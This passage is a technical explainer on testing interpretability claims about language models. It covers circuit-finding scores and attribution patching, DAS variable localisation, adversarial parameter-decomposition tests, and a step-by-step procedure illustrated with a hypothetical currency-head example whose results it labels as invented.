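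$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

If $f$ is 0.4 for circuits with up to half of the connections and 1 for larger ones, CPR is 0.7 and CMD is 0.3. A good method has a high CPR if its purpose is to find components that help the model reach the right answer, or a CMD near zero if its purpose is to match the full model. CPR can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely, but matching the full model means including those heads.

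The obvious way to rank connections is to patch them one at a time, but this takes a separate run for each connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score $m$ changes with an activation $a$:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a'$ is the activation on the other input. The estimate is poor when the gradient changes between $a$ and $a'$, so a refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs or the two activations.

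The first three columns of the table give CMD scores on two tasks, where lower is better. The last column uses the model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit, and gives the chance that a method ranks a connection inside that circuit above one outside it, so higher is better. The last two rows come from a competition based on the benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

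| Method | John and Mary, GPT-2 small | John and Mary, Qwen 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
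| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Filtering out unstable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |

Mueller and colleagues name integrated gradients between inputs as the best method, taking both scores and all tasks into account. Patching each connection did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit, even though it measures what the other methods only estimate. They suggest this may be because they used fewer examples for it, to save time. Patching also measures each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many are missing together.

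The competition drew eight methods for finding circuits, from three teams. Their improvements in CMD were mostly around 0.01. Averaging four methods raised the best CPR score from 2.30 to 2.43 for GPT-2 small and from 1.63 to 1.88 for Qwen on the John-and-Mary task. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, because the best method depends on which score is used. One team's idea of repeating the ranking on resampled data and dropping any connection whose effect changes sign would also be useful outside the competition.

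These scores are weak evidence of whether a method can find a single decisive component. CMD weights all circuit sizes equally, so if $f$ is between 0 and 1, circuits with under 1% of the connections contribute at most 0.01. A method could fail completely at those sizes and still score 0.02.

### Finding a variable inside an activation

In the other track, a method has to find where a model represents one variable of a proposed algorithm. Suppose the model calculates 17 + 25 and we patch in the value of the "carry the one" variable from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the method has found the right subspace, the model should output 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such patches that produce the predicted answer.

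One of the tasks includes a test of specificity that uses the continent, country and language of cities. Patching the country of Paris with that of Tokyo should change the model's answer about which country Paris is in, but not its answer about the continent. Half of the prompts are about the patched attribute and half are about another one. The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

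| What they patched | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 53% | 47% | 47% |
| Selected features from a sparse autoencoder | 64% | 50% | 55% |
| Selected neurons | 68% | 53% | 58% |
| A subspace trained with DAS | 75% | 58% | 63% |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear step (competition entry) | 84% | 70% | 72% |

Patching the whole activation scores only about half because it changes all three attributes together. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features from a model's activations without labels, did no better than plain neurons. DAS, which trains a subspace to have the desired effect, scored highest on the original benchmark.

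The competition entry in the table improved on DAS by 9 to 12 points, but the gain may not reflect better localisation. Arad and colleagues cite a finding that nonlinear maps can be flexible enough to find almost any variable, even one that the model doesn't contain. In that case, the map may be doing the calculation itself. Arad and colleagues call for more controls, and a natural one would be the network with random weights that Makelov and colleagues used.

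A low score is ambiguous too. DAS predicted the effect of patching the carried digit only 54% of the time in Llama, and no method beat chance in Gemma 2 2B. Mueller and colleagues point out that these models may not carry digits at all, in which case there was nothing for the methods to find.

### Removing everything said not to matter

Most tests of a circuit remove everything outside it at once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. If some parts of a network don't matter on an input, the output should stay the same when we remove *any* combination of them, wholly or partly.

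Suppose component A adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle" and component B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so we could leave both out of the explanation under the usual test. But removing only A lowers the logit by 3, so both components matter under the stricter standard.

The researchers use this standard to divide a network's weights into parts, instead of accepting heads or neurons as the units. They write each weight matrix as a sum of many simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row. For every token, a second network gives each part $c$ an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The strength of that part may then be set to any value $m_c$ with

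$$g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A part with an importance of 1 must stay at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength from full down to zero. Training keeps the importances as low as possible while preserving the output.

Nobody can try every combination of strengths. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, the group's earlier method, tried random ones. The new method also searches for the combination that changes the output most, by repeatedly adjusting the strengths in whichever direction increases the change fastest. This test is much harder to pass, because a random combination is unlikely to remove A, keep B at full strength, and do the same to every other pair that cancels out.

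When applied to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, the method produced about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. In the attention layers, these parts usually spanned several heads, so even a correctly identified mechanism may not correspond to a single head.

The next table shows how far the model's predictions moved, measured by KL divergence, when the search for harmful removals ran for longer. KL divergence is zero if the predictions are unchanged. If the original model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the altered model gave that word a probability of 44%, and 3.84 would mean 2%.

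| Steps of the search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The decomposition partly resists a short search but fails completely against a long one. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and add that complete resistance would not necessarily be desirable. One reason might be that tiny effects add up. If each of the roughly 9,800 parts that don't matter for a token could shift a logit by 0.001, a search could combine them into a shift of almost 10, even though it would be reasonable to leave any one of them out of the explanation.

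If a single head were solely responsible for a behaviour, removing any combination of the other heads should not affect that behaviour. Hardly any head could pass this test, because heads depend on earlier heads for their inputs. A weaker but still useful test is to search for the combination of supposedly irrelevant components whose removal does the most damage, and to report how large that damage is.

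### A working procedure

Each of the following tests addresses a different way in which a localisation claim can be wrong.

1. Fix the inputs, the score and the substitute activation in advance, and write down what result would count against the claim. Otherwise it is easy to settle on whichever combination favours the component.
2. Intervene in both directions, by corrupting the component in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted one. If the two effects differ, the component's effect depends on the state of others.
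3. Do the same to random components of the same type, size and depth. If we chose the component because it had the largest effect, we should first measure it again on fresh inputs, since the largest of many noisy measurements is usually too high.
4. Measure other behaviours. Some should be unrelated, to detect general damage. Others should be close relatives, to detect a component that does something broader than the claim says.
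5. Ablate the component together with any that contribute more when it is missing. This reveals backups.
6. Search for rival sites as thoroughly as for the original one. If the evidence is a trained edit or direction, train one at other sites too, because optimised edits can succeed at randomly chosen heads.
7. Repeat the experiment with new names and new wording. The benchmark's private test set for the John-and-Mary task, for instance, uses names and objects that are absent from the public data.

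Suppose someone claims that an attention head is responsible for naming currencies. The model completes "The currency of Japan is the" with "yen", and zeroing the head lowers accuracy on 100 such prompts from 95% to 40%.

To test the claim, we fix a new set of prompts, in pairs that differ only in the country, such as Japan and Mexico. The score is the logit of "yen" minus the logit of "peso". It averages 4 on the original prompt and −4 when we swap the country, so the head can account for at most 8 points. The remaining six tests might give these results:

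| Test | Invented result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions | Corrupting the head costs 3 points; restoring it recovers 1 | It works in combination with other components |
| Random heads | Corrupting one costs 0.1 points on average and 0.4 at most | The effect is not general damage |
| Other behaviours | The head matters as much for capitals and languages, but not for grammar | It is not specific to currencies |
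| Joint ablation | Corrupting a later head costs 0.2 points alone, but the two together cost 5 | The later head is a partial backup |
| Rival sites | Corrupting an early MLP at the country's name costs 3.5 points | The head is not the only important site |
| New inputs | The cost is 2.9 points for new countries, but 0.7 for "People in Japan pay in" | The result depends on the wording |

The original measurement may have been accurate, but "currency head" would be as wrong a name as "Donkey Kong transistor". The results support the narrower claim that, on prompts with this wording, the head works with an early MLP to help supply facts about the country, and that a later head can partly replace the first head.
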